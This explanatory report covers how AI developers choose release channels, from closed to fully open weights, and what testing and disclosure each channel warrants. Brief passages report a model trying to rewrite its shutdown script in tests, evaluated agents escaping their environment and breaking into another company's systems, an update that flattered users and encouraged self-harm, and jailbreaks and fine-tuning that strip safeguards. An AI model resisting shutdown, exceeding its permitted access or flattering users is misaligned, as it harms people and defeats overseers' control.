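# How Much Testing and Disclosure an AI Model Needs Before Release, by Model Type and Openness

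## Levels of openness and what a developer controls at each

A developer releases a trained AI model by making it available for other people to use, study or modify. The developer can instead keep the model inside the company. To release it, the developer can let the public use it through an app or a programming interface, or publish the model's files for download. Many developers do more than one of these. The choice largely determines what the developer can do later if the model proves dangerous or faulty, and how much outsiders can find out about the model for themselves.

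Publishing a model's files is irreversible. A developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can withdraw a model once strangers have copied its files (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). Thinking Machines Lab also calls release irreversible in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published after it released two downloadable language models, and undertakes to choose "the most open option the evidence supports". The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which also publishes its models, adopted a policy in December 2026 that requires separate approvals for its hosted service and for public download. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek considers which channel and conditions suit each model rather than simply choosing between open and closed.

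The most important files are the weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions) that a model acquires in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of new examples to change its behavior. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is also stored in the weights, so fine-tuning can remove it.

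### From closed to fully open

Irene Solaiman, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, proposed a scale to replace the simple division between open and closed. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) covers systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 and distinguishes six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open.

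Only the developer, and sometimes only one team within it, can access any part of a fully closed system. Google kept its image generator Imagen fully closed when it announced the model, and DeepMind did the same with its language model Gopher. In practice, a closed model may also have a few invited testers.

In a gradual or staged release, the developer widens access over a planned period, watching for misuse and studying possible harms between stages. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, in four sizes over nine months. Staged release doesn't fit neatly on the scale of openness, because at any given moment the model is at one of the other levels. The developer can keep to the planned schedule only while the weights stay secure. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights afterwards, but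 they leaked 12 days later.

Hosted access means people use the model through a website or app while it runs on the developer's servers, as with ChatGPT. An API (application programming interface) lets other people's software send requests to those servers, so they can build products on the model or test it with thousands of scripted questions. A model that the public can reach only in these ways is called API-only.

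Some APIs also allow fine-tuning. Solaiman mentions this as an added function, but it deserves its own level because the customer can change how the model behaves even though the weights never leave the developer's servers. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) warns that fine-tuning through an API can also override a model's safeguards, even when the customer means no harm. The developer can still examine the training examples that the customer uploads, filter the altered model's output and close the account.

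Developers can offer a model's weights as a public download, which anyone can take, or as a gated download, which requires people to apply or register and accept terms first. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends gated downloads, limited to credentialed researchers, for frontier models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. Gates have a mixed record at best. Meta restricted its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, but the weights were online a week after it began taking requests, according to Brammer's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (2023). Solaiman had already noted that researchers share files within their own circles, though she still considered gating a useful barrier. Gating slows a model's spread and gives the developer a list of names, but if many people want the model, it may only briefly delay public access.

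A fully open model comes with its training data, training code and documentation as well as its weights. Solaiman's examples include GPT-J, from the research collective EleutherAI, and BLOOM, which more than a thousand volunteer researchers built.

### Open-weight and open source

Most downloadable models are only open-weight, though companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source". The developer of an open-weight model releases the weights but keeps back the datasets and the training code. The weights are enough to run and fine-tune the model, but they do not show what data it was trained on, and nobody can rebuild the model from them.

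The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, set a stricter standard in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. People must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", meaning a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Data that the developer cannot share may stay private, provided that the description covers their origin, selection, labelling and filtering. The same conditions apply to the phrase "open source weights", so weights released alone do not qualify, even under a permissive licence.

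White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, offer a ranking instead of a single test. They list 17 components of a release and sort them into three classes, each including the one below it:

- Class III, Open Model: the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a data card.
- Class II, Open Tooling: also the code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data.
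- Class I, Open Science: also the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a full research paper and weights saved at intermediate points in training.

Class I requires more data disclosure than the Open Source Initiative does, because developers must release the datasets themselves and not just a description of them. White and colleagues also consider what the recipient may lawfully do with a model. They refuse to call BLOOM open because its licence forbids certain uses, although Solaiman placed it at the most open end of her scale, which is based on what the developer has published. Meta's Llama 2 also fails White and colleagues' standard. Meta called it open source, but Brammer notes that the licence required very large companies to pay a fee and barred everyone from using the model to train others.

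Licence terms matter a great deal to a business that wants to build on a model, but they do much less to restrain someone who means to misuse it. *Beyond the Binary* cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which the licence prohibited, as a sign that such terms give little practical protection once the weights are public.

### What the developer can still control

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts a model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model after release. The developer can do none of these for a copy that someone has downloaded.

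| Level | Monitor use? | Filter inputs and outputs? | Ban users? | Patch the model? | Withdraw it? | What an outsider can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only what the developer publishes or shows to invited testers |
| Hosted app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Answers to typed prompts, after any filtering |
| API | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Answers to large scripted tests; sometimes the probabilities behind them |
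| API with fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The same, and how further training changes the model |
| Gated download | No; the developer knows only who applied | No | Can refuse new downloads, not disable copies | Only for users who install the new version | No; can only stop new downloads | Weights and internal workings, for approved users |
| Public download | No | No | No | Only for users who install the new version | No; can only remove the official copy | Weights and internal workings, for anyone |
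| Fully open | No | No | No | Only for users who install the new version | No; can only remove the official copy | Weights, training data, code and documentation |

The developer's control drops sharply between the API with fine-tuning and the gated download, when the weights leave its servers. Also publishing the training data and code doesn't change any of the five columns about control, but it lets outsiders learn much more. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, also varies the requirements in its guidance by release channel.

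A "yes" in the table means that the developer has the lever, though it may not always work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates content filters as very effective against misuse and accidental harm, but vulnerable to some attacks. Monitoring can also miss a harmful task if a user divides it into steps that each look innocent. All of the levers depend on nobody stealing or leaking the weights.

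A host that finds a flaw can correct the model for every user at once, whereas a fix to an open-weight model reaches only those who choose to adopt it. Tse and colleagues warn that if many products rely on the same downloaded model, an unrepaired flaw can cause failures in all of them together. But the host's power to change a model also makes it harder for outsiders to study. A downloaded copy stays the same, while hosted models can change without notice, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues observe, so a researcher who tested one last month cannot be sure of testing the same model today.

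Direct access to the weights also permits studies that an ordinary API does not. Researchers can examine a model's internal computations to trace how it arrives at its answers, and outside testers can try the same tampering that an attacker would.

A developer that both hosts and publishes the same model, as DeepSeek does, falls in two rows of the table. It can ban a customer from its own service, but the customer can keep using a downloaded copy. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains that the guardrails on DeepSeek's servers do not come with the downloaded weights. Under its new policy, DeepSeek therefore leaves those guardrails off when it tests any model it plans to publish.

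### Documents and tests

Developers describe their models in several kinds of document, and in practice the kinds overlap.

A model card is a document published with a model that describes its makeup, intended uses, limits and test results. Prospective users can check it to see whether the developer meant the model for their task. A system card is longer and covers the model as deployed, with its filters and other safeguards, so it can show how well those safeguards worked in testing. A technical report explains how the developer built the model and how well it performs, but White and colleagues do not expect it to contain enough detail for someone else to reproduce the work. A training-data summary gives the sources of the data and how the developer selected and processed them, which can reveal likely biases or private or copyrighted material. DeepSeek has promised a model card with every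 general-purpose release and a technical report "where appropriate", according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi.

The results in these documents come from different kinds of tests. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, usually on a fixed set of tasks, and can reveal an unintended dangerous skill. A low score is weaker evidence that the skill is absent, because better prompting or further training might have drawn it out. In red-teaming, people search for inputs that make the model misbehave. They can find ways around its safeguards, but they cannot show that they have found them all.

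A worst-case test measures what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards or trained it for harm, which gives the developer an estimate of what a determined downloader could obtain. OpenAI assessed resistance to tampering in a similar way before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed-weight model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. Whether such a result should stop a release depends partly on marginal risk, the risk that the release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible.

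An external assessment is a test or review by an organisation independent of the developer, and it can expose errors and omissions in the developer's own account. DeepSeek commissioned one from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, which published its findings in November 2026. In one test, the DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them, ChinaTechNews reported. The 12% figure is accurate for the hosted service, but a system card that gave only that figure would mislead anyone deciding whether to publish the weights, which can be run without those guardrails.

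### Available and usable

The levels of access describe what a developer has made available, but not how many people can use it in practice. Solaiman later thought her original scale had paid too little attention to this. With Bommasani and colleagues, she separated availability from accessibility, which depends on technical usability, resources such as hardware and money, and whether the model is useful to a given group, for example in its own language.

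Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was available to anyone who accepted its licence, but it was hard to use. Running it locally at reduced numerical precision took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues priced at about $200,000, excluding servers. At the original precision, the chips alone came to about $300,000. By contrast, ChatGPT's weights are secret, but anyone who can type can use it, including people with violent plans. In a talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) cited the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck on 1 January 2025 and had used ChatGPT to work on his attack. She attributed this to the ease of the interface rather than to anything particular about the model.

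Large open-weight models can be misused even though they are expensive to run. Tse and colleagues expect the cost of running and fine-tuning the largest ones to confine serious misuse mostly to well-resourced groups. But a user can rent chips by the hour instead of buying them, and other companies soon offered Llama 3.1 405B through their own APIs, at about $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input. Those companies can monitor and ban their customers, but Meta cannot. Developers also train small models to imitate large ones. DeepSeek published several such versions of its R1 reasoning model, and the smaller ones run on a personal computer. The hardware barrier can therefore fall after release without any action by the original developer, who cannot raise it again.

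## Setting requirements by model type and release channel

A middle view sets requirements by model type and release channel together, rather than by either alone. A developer keeps far more control over a hosted model than over a downloaded one, so two equally capable models call for different precautions if the developer can still repair only one of them. Capability also matters, because hardly anyone would want the same tests for a downloadable music generator and a downloadable model that writes working cyberattacks. Supporters of this view usually add that the developer should widen access in steps and review the evidence from each step before taking the next.

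Tse and colleagues also weigh the exposure a release creates against what the society receiving the model can absorb. That capacity depends, for example, on the society's cybersecurity and on whether companies that make DNA to order check what their customers request. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable the next, so a developer could not judge whether a release is acceptable from a capability score alone.

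### The Partnership on AI guidance

The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* develops this view in detail. The coalition released these voluntary recommendations in 2023 and later expanded them. On the guidance's website, a developer selects a model type and a release type and gets a checklist for that combination.

The Partnership on AI distinguishes three model types:

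- Specialised models do a narrow, well-defined job and have little potential for harm elsewhere. The example is a music generator.
- Advanced models include chatbots and generators of code, images, video and speech, as well as narrow models for scientific or other high-consequence work.
- Frontier models significantly exceed the current state of the art, use far more computing power than is usual, show signs of learning by themselves, or can act in the world instead of only returning information.

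A developer whose model fits more than one type should choose the more capable type. The type also depends on how people could misuse the model. The Partnership on AI counts a voice-cloning model as advanced, even though it does only one job, because people can use it for impersonation.

The four release types are open access, restricted access, closed development and research release. The first three correspond to open-weight, API-only and closed models. A research release shares a model with limited functions to demonstrate an idea, so it differs from the others mainly in its purpose.

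The checklists generally divide each item into baseline practices, which are the suggested minimum, and recommended practices, which go further. For a specialised open model, for example, the baseline for internal evaluation covers fairness, harmful outputs and foreseeable unintended uses. Testing whether somebody could undo the safety features with further training is only a recommended practice, so a developer can meet the minimum without running any worst-case test.

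The table compares four of the twelve combinations.

| | Specialised, open | Advanced, open | Frontier, API or hosted | Frontier, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Internal tests; trying to undo the safety features is recommended only | Internal and external tests, including further training to bring out harmful behavior | Internal tests, external evaluation, and red-teaming by staff and outsiders | Internal tests, and red-teaming by staff and outsiders; no separate external evaluation |
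| Public reporting | A "key ingredient list" (such as computing power, architecture and approach to training data); test methods, results and gaps | Data sources; reports on use and violations, from hosts where the developer cannot see use | As for specialised open models, except where publication would be dangerous; also environmental and labor impacts | Environmental impacts only |
| Downstream documentation | To industry standards; details of uses and limits are recommended only | Model card, safety guidance and safety tools | Uses, limits, ways to reduce risk and safe development practices | No item |
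| Safeguards | Features that are hard to remove, where applicable; a restrictive licence is recommended only | Filtered training data, durable built-in safeguards, watermarks and a restrictive licence; further filters from app developers | Built-in safety features, terms of use, identity or eligibility checks, rate limits and content filters | Security against leaks; no item on use |
| Monitoring | Light monitoring of public feedback, recommended only | Divided among the developer, hosts and app developers | Continuous, with incident reporting and rules for restricting, suspending or retiring the model | No item |

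The checklist for hosted frontier models is the most demanding of the four, partly because a host can do what it requires. The Partnership on AI wants outside evaluators to have enough access, computing resources and time to do their work before deployment. It also wants the developer to prepare a "pre-systems card" before research starts, setting out the planned training data, tests and safety evaluations. Its recommended practices include writing a safety case for developing the model at all.

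For advanced open models, the Partnership on AI drops the division into baseline and recommended practices and assigns each task to whoever can carry it out. The developer filters the training data and tests the model. A company that fine-tunes the model tries to preserve its safeguards, and an app developer adds filters suited to the product. A hosting service such as Hugging Face can review a model's documentation, act on complaints and stop hosting it. The service can directly monitor customers who run the model on its servers, but it has to rely on reports of abuse for those who download it. This division is sensible, but much of the checklist describes what the parties "can" or "could" do, so it would be hard to show that any of them had fallen short.

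In its checklist for closed frontier models, the Partnership on AI tells developers to disclose red-teaming results in line with "guidance below on public reporting", but no such guidance follows. The checklist also omits monitoring. The Partnership intends it for internal deployments in which a company builds a model directly into its products, so the model may well affect customers. Models can also harm outsiders while a company is still testing them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A checklist for closed models should therefore cover monitoring, even if it leaves out customer documentation for models that have no customers.

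The Partnership on AI advises developers who want to publish a frontier model to "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" if the model can act in the world or shows unusual abilities to learn by itself. Open access may become viable later, once the developer has demonstrated adequate safeguards. The Partnership does not specify how much confidence in those safeguards would be enough.

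### Image generators and biological models

Much of the debate about model release concerns chatbots, and many standard tests measure what a chatbot knows or can do. These tests can miss the main danger of other types of model.

Sexual images of real people made without their consent and sexual images of children are among the gravest concerns with image generators. The Partnership on AI's *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models* singled out both in 2024. Research had not yet found that open models significantly increased safety risks in general, but the Partnership on AI thought they might make these images easier to produce than closed models or earlier tools did. An image generator can cause this harm without being near the frontier, and questions about biology or hacking don't test for it.

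The precautions also differ, and they start before training. The Partnership on AI wants developers to compare their training data with databases of known child abuse material and remove and report any matches. Developers should also separate depictions of children from adult sexual content in the training set, because a model might otherwise learn to combine the two even if the data contained no abuse images.

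Some safeguards work for only some types of model. According to the same checklist, watermarks and cryptographic records of origin show promise for images, audio and video, but no robust method existed for text when the Partnership on AI wrote the checklist. A host can mark text as its model generates it, but a person running a downloaded copy can skip that step.

Biological design models can need different safeguards from chatbots. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its collaborators released in 2025 with its training data and code, reads and generates DNA sequences. A chatbot's developer can train it to decline dangerous questions, but that safeguard is of little use for Evo 2, which does not hold conversations. As a safeguard, its developers instead left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, out of the training data.

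Filtering training data suits an open release because it takes effect before the weights exist. Tse and colleagues argue that downstream users cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned. They cite studies in which language models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models patched after training, with no loss on unrelated tasks. However, users can still supply the missing information when running the model, and researchers do not yet know which training content produces which capability.

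Filtering may also work better for some dangers than for others. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that much of biology depends on specific findings, such as protocols and reagents, that a model learns from specific documents. A developer might be able to remove those documents without harming ordinary use. Hacking skill looks harder to separate from programming skill, which nearly every developer wants to improve.

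Failing to distinguish between model types can also confuse the policy debate. *Beyond the Binary* compares two 2025 reports on AI and biology. The US National Academies focused on biological design tools and concluded that these could not autonomously produce a pandemic-level pathogen. The research organisation RAND examined large language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. Both reports said an attacker would still need substantial expertise, but they conveyed very different levels of urgency. A government that read only one report could easily apply its conclusion to the wrong kind of model.

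### Widening access in steps

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the usual precedent for staged release. OpenAI worried that people would use the language model to produce misleading text in bulk, so it published the smallest version in February and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then, it reported, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could have stopped at any stage, but it could not have withdrawn the weights it had already published. Later proposals put reversible stages, such as API access, before any publication of weights.

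*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes keeping most models open to everyone. For frontier models above a safety threshold, credentialed researchers could download the weights under rules like those of UK Biobank, which shares health data only with approved researchers who meet its security standards. Other people could experiment with these models in a sandbox without receiving their weights. If no safe channel exists for a model, the developer should not release it, even if most of the world then never gets access. The proposal leaves setting the thresholds to government AI safety institutes and to specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

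Tse and colleagues tie the release channel to three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights if the risk would remain broadly acceptable even after other people removed the safeguards. In the yellow zone, it can use gated downloads, give access to vetted researchers, or host the model while it evaluates releasing the weights. In the red zone, it suspends the release.

The Chinese developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, co-wrote Tse and colleagues' framework with Concordia AI. In August 2026, it carried out the best-documented staged release of an open-weight model so far. The model, GLM-5.3, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks on real vulnerabilities, compared with 24.4% for its predecessor. The best proprietary models scored above 76%.

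Z.AI announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings first. Z.AI then offered broader access and an API before publishing the weights. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.AI reserved the most sensitive exploit features for the vetted partners while it hosted the model.

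Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. It kept the weights and gave access only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level before long and wanted to give defenders time to repair their software first. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months later. Z.AI also restricted early access, but it scheduled the delay around its own safety work.

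Thinking Machines Lab generalizes this practice into a rule that developers should choose, at each step, the most open option the evidence supports. It applied the rule to its own Inkling models and published their weights after its tests suggested that they added little risk beyond what was already available. The evidence has to cover the surrounding defenses as well as the model, so a model that a developer holds back today may become safe to publish once those defenses improve. The stages also don't have to end in publication.

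Each stage in this scheme has a purpose beyond delay. Early API access lets defenders find and patch weaknesses. Hosted fine-tuning lets vetted defenders build their own protective tools, although Thinking Machines Lab admits that it also allows worse misuse than an ordinary API does. Vetted safety researchers can study the model's internals. During a period of monitored public access, the developer can then see how people try to misuse the model while there is still time to intervene. OpenAI had no comparable way to see how people used the published versions of GPT-2.

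### Outdated categories, token stages and late access

Model categories go out of date quickly. The Partnership on AI treats the ability to take actions in the world as a sign of a frontier model, which was reasonable in 2023. Ordinary coding assistants now routinely run commands, so many middling models would count as frontier on a literal reading. The comparison with the current state of the art has the opposite problem, because a model stops counting as frontier as soon as better ones appear, even though it can still write the same exploits.

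Updates can also make a model's classification out of date. In the model card *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI says that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after its first, general training. It also says that cyber capability developed faster than it expected. A developer that had classified GLM-5.2 and treated GLM-5.3 as a routine update would have missed the most important change, the increase in cyber capability.

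Supporters of categories answer that a model should be reassessed when it changes. The Partnership on AI wants developers to go through its guidance again after any significant update. Tse and colleagues would have developers retest the affected parts of a model whenever they materially change its training data, post-training, architecture, ability to use tools or release channel. Someone must also keep the categories themselves up to date. The Partnership on AI calls its guidance a living document, yet its examples of chatbots include Bard, which Google renamed in early 2024.

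A more serious objection is that a stage can become a formality. A review of the evidence is useful only if some result would stop the next step, and Z.AI gave its approximate release date before the review had finished. The model card contains detailed scores for coding and hacking but no results from the safety evaluations or the partners' tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two weeks changed anything. The Partnership on AI's baseline includes publishing methods, results and gaps even for specialised open models, and by that standard Z.AI disclosed too little.

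The limited evidence available does not favor Z.AI. In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, and anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away, so the comparison is weak evidence about which company made the better release decision. But it does cast doubt on how much Z.AI strengthened its controls during the delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.AI's temporary guardrails with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using their most capable models for security exploits.

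Even a weak first attempt may set a useful precedent. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia AI's work with Z.AI means he is not neutral, but other labs can still follow the public example. A developer could make a stage more than a formality by writing down in advance which results would stop the release and letting an outside organisation check them. Thinking Machines Lab has not yet done this. It acknowledges that it still has to decide what evidence justifies moving to the next stage, how to allow for uncertainty, and how to measure whether defenses are ready. Until it does, choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" depends heavily on the judgment of a company that wants to publish.

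Supporters of openness complain that staged access keeps defenders waiting along with attackers. Hugging Face had a related problem when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The guardrails on US frontier models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reports. A small company or a volunteer who maintains free software may never appear on a list of trusted partners.

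The stages are too short for other defenders. Z.AI launched a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and Axios reported that more than a thousand of them were critical or high-severity. Two weeks is very little time to repair them. A delay that is too long for an investigator who needs the model now can still be too short for a maintainer who has to fix the flaws it finds.

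Developers can reduce this conflict by giving different people access at different times. OpenAI's and Anthropic's registration schemes allow this, and Z.AI offered to scan open-source maintainers' code with a GLM model on request. Thinking Machines Lab proposes early access for vetted defenders, and accepts that the stages must move fast enough for the lessons from each to remain relevant. These measures should help defenders who are easy to identify, but they do less for a security team that has to run and adapt a model on its own machines, perhaps because its data cannot leave the premises. Such a team needs the weights, at least through a gated download.

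No developer fully controls how long each stage of a release lasts. The weights may leak, as Stable Diffusion's did, or a rival may publish a comparable model. *Beyond the Binary* gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic took extra precautions with Claude Opus 4 because of possible weapons risks, and DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. The head start Anthropic gave defenders with Mythos Preview likewise shrank when Z.AI published GLM-5.3, even though Mythos Preview's weights had never left Anthropic. A developer planning a staged release therefore has to estimate how soon a similar model will become available elsewhere, and get the most urgent repairs done before then.

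## Requiring stricter tests for downloadable weights

Some researchers and developers think publishing a model's weights should require stronger evidence of safety than offering the same model through an API. They accept staged release but treat the final step, from API access to downloadable weights, differently from the earlier ones because the developer cannot undo it.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this case with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better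 version, but it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that a developer in that position can still slow the model's spread by stopping downloads, and can make it obsolete sooner by releasing a safer replacement. Both measures work best on people who simply want a good, current model. Someone who has already adapted a copy for crime has little reason to switch.

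Irreversibility would matter less if tests could establish that a model was safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that, despite extensive evaluations, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction. Because Anthropic kept the weights, it could watch for such use and tighten the safeguards. A developer that publishes weights after equally inconclusive tests cannot withdraw them if it later discovers a danger the tests missed.

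The developer of an open-weight model may never learn what its testing missed. A host can find a pattern of abuse in its logs and trace it to particular accounts. After a public download, the evidence is on other people's machines, and Casper and colleagues note that this makes it hard even to compare the harms of open release with the benefits. A year without known incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

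A downloadable model can do well on ordinary safety tests and still be misused. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models to jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. It added that people who run such a model themselves can circumvent the safeguards regardless. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced models that users have deliberately stripped of guardrails. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

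### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Tse and colleagues' framework turns this argument into a procedure. It is a companion to a general risk framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. Many of the general framework's precautions assume that the developer can restrict access, monitor use or withdraw the model. Tse and colleagues look for where that assumption fails and propose substitute precautions. They limit the procedure to open-weight models that approach or match the frontier in dangerous domains, to avoid burdening other developers.

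They take the terms "red lines" and "yellow lines" from the general framework. Red lines are outcomes nobody should accept, and yellow lines are early signs that a developer needs stronger precautions. They consider four dimensions when judging how close an open-weight model comes to these lines.

The deployment environment is the place where a model runs, together with the local rules and any oversight. A downloaded model may run in a hospital, at a bank or on a hobbyist's computer, in any country. A company that hosts the model sees only part of what its customers do, but it can impose the same settings on all of them.

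The threat source is whatever could set off the harm. Tse and colleagues include malicious users, human error, failures in connected systems and flaws in the model itself. Open weights add to all of these, partly because strangers' modifications can make a model behave in ways nobody predicted.

Enabling capability means the skills that make a particular harm possible, especially any "bottleneck" skill without which an attempt to cause that harm would fail. An assessor can judge a hosted model as the provider runs it, with refusals and monitoring in place. For an open-weight model, the relevant measure is the greatest enabling capability that a well-resourced outsider could produce by training the model further.

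Societal resilience is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Open release can increase resilience, because defenders can adapt the model and run it on their own systems. It is uncertain whether they can do so faster than attackers.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together create more risk than the society can absorb. Tse and colleagues ask for a "holistic judgment" and offer no formula, so two careful reviewers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

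They are more concrete about who might misuse it, and distinguish four types of actor:

- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on ready-made software and published jailbreaks.
- Skilled developers work on a single machine with publicly available tools for fine-tuning and editing models.
- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to the developer's own.

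A host can try to exclude some of these people, but a public download reaches all of them, and the groups can help one another. If a professional team strips out the safeguards and uploads the result, an ordinary user who could not have removed them alone can download it. A developer that tested only what ordinary users could do with the official version would therefore underestimate the risk.

This is why the same capability can cross a threshold in an open-weight model but not in a hosted one. Suppose a model can plan most of an attack on a company's network. If the model is behind an API, filters will block some attempts and the host will ban some of the attackers. Once the weights are public, the developer has no such controls, so the same skill may pose too much risk. Tse and colleagues therefore set a lower capability threshold for open-weight models. They say this threshold could rise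 over time if the community around open models gets better at finding threats. They also admit that the contrast with hosted models is less clear in practice, since closed companies' controls sometimes fail too.

An assessor who follows this advice could count the same danger twice. Tse and colleagues define the lower threshold for the model as released, with its safeguards intact, but they also tell assessors to measure what the model can do with those safeguards removed. That measurement already accounts for the loss of safeguards, so an assessor who has made it should lower the threshold only to reflect the wider range of users and settings.

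The assessment puts the model in one of the framework's three zones: green for publication, yellow for restricted or staged access, and red for suspension. Even a green release requires baseline safety practices, documentation and a way for users to report harm. If a published model is later found to be red, the developer can no longer suspend it, and hosting platforms and defenders have to limit the damage.

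Publishing a model's weights changes the yellow zone most. The general framework handles yellow risks by checking customers' identities, restricting what goes in and out of the API, and overseeing where the model runs. Publication removes these controls, so a model that depends on them should not be available for public download. For most purposes, a yellow rating means the weights should not be published yet.

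Researchers have looked for technical ways to give people partial access to a model, but none seems ready for the largest models. A developer could keep some of the model's layers on its own servers, but attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions of small models, and nobody knows how much harder this becomes at larger scales. Developers could also release an encrypted model that runs only with their cooperation. Casper and colleagues report that existing encryption methods are practical for models with tens of millions of parameters. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

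Chinese standards bodies have also addressed open models, but with lighter demands. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the standards committee TC260 released version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2025 partly in response to the global spread of open-source models. Tse and colleagues cite the framework's call for model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses, and tell users about the risks and security responsibilities of downloading a model. These measures would inform honest users but would not reveal what a model can do once its safeguards are removed. TC260 has since issued version 3.0, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered in September 2026.

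Beijing may be moving closer to the stricter view. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging approach in which developers could release basic capabilities freely, frontier capabilities would undergo a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay within China.

### What a developer would have to do first

The central demand is for a worst-case test of what an attacker could achieve with the model. Ordinary testing, in which an evaluator types prompts and scores the answers, gives only a lower bound. Testers get a better estimate of the maximum by retraining or editing the model, and the UK AI Security Institute calls this kind of evaluation a crucial step for open-weight releases.

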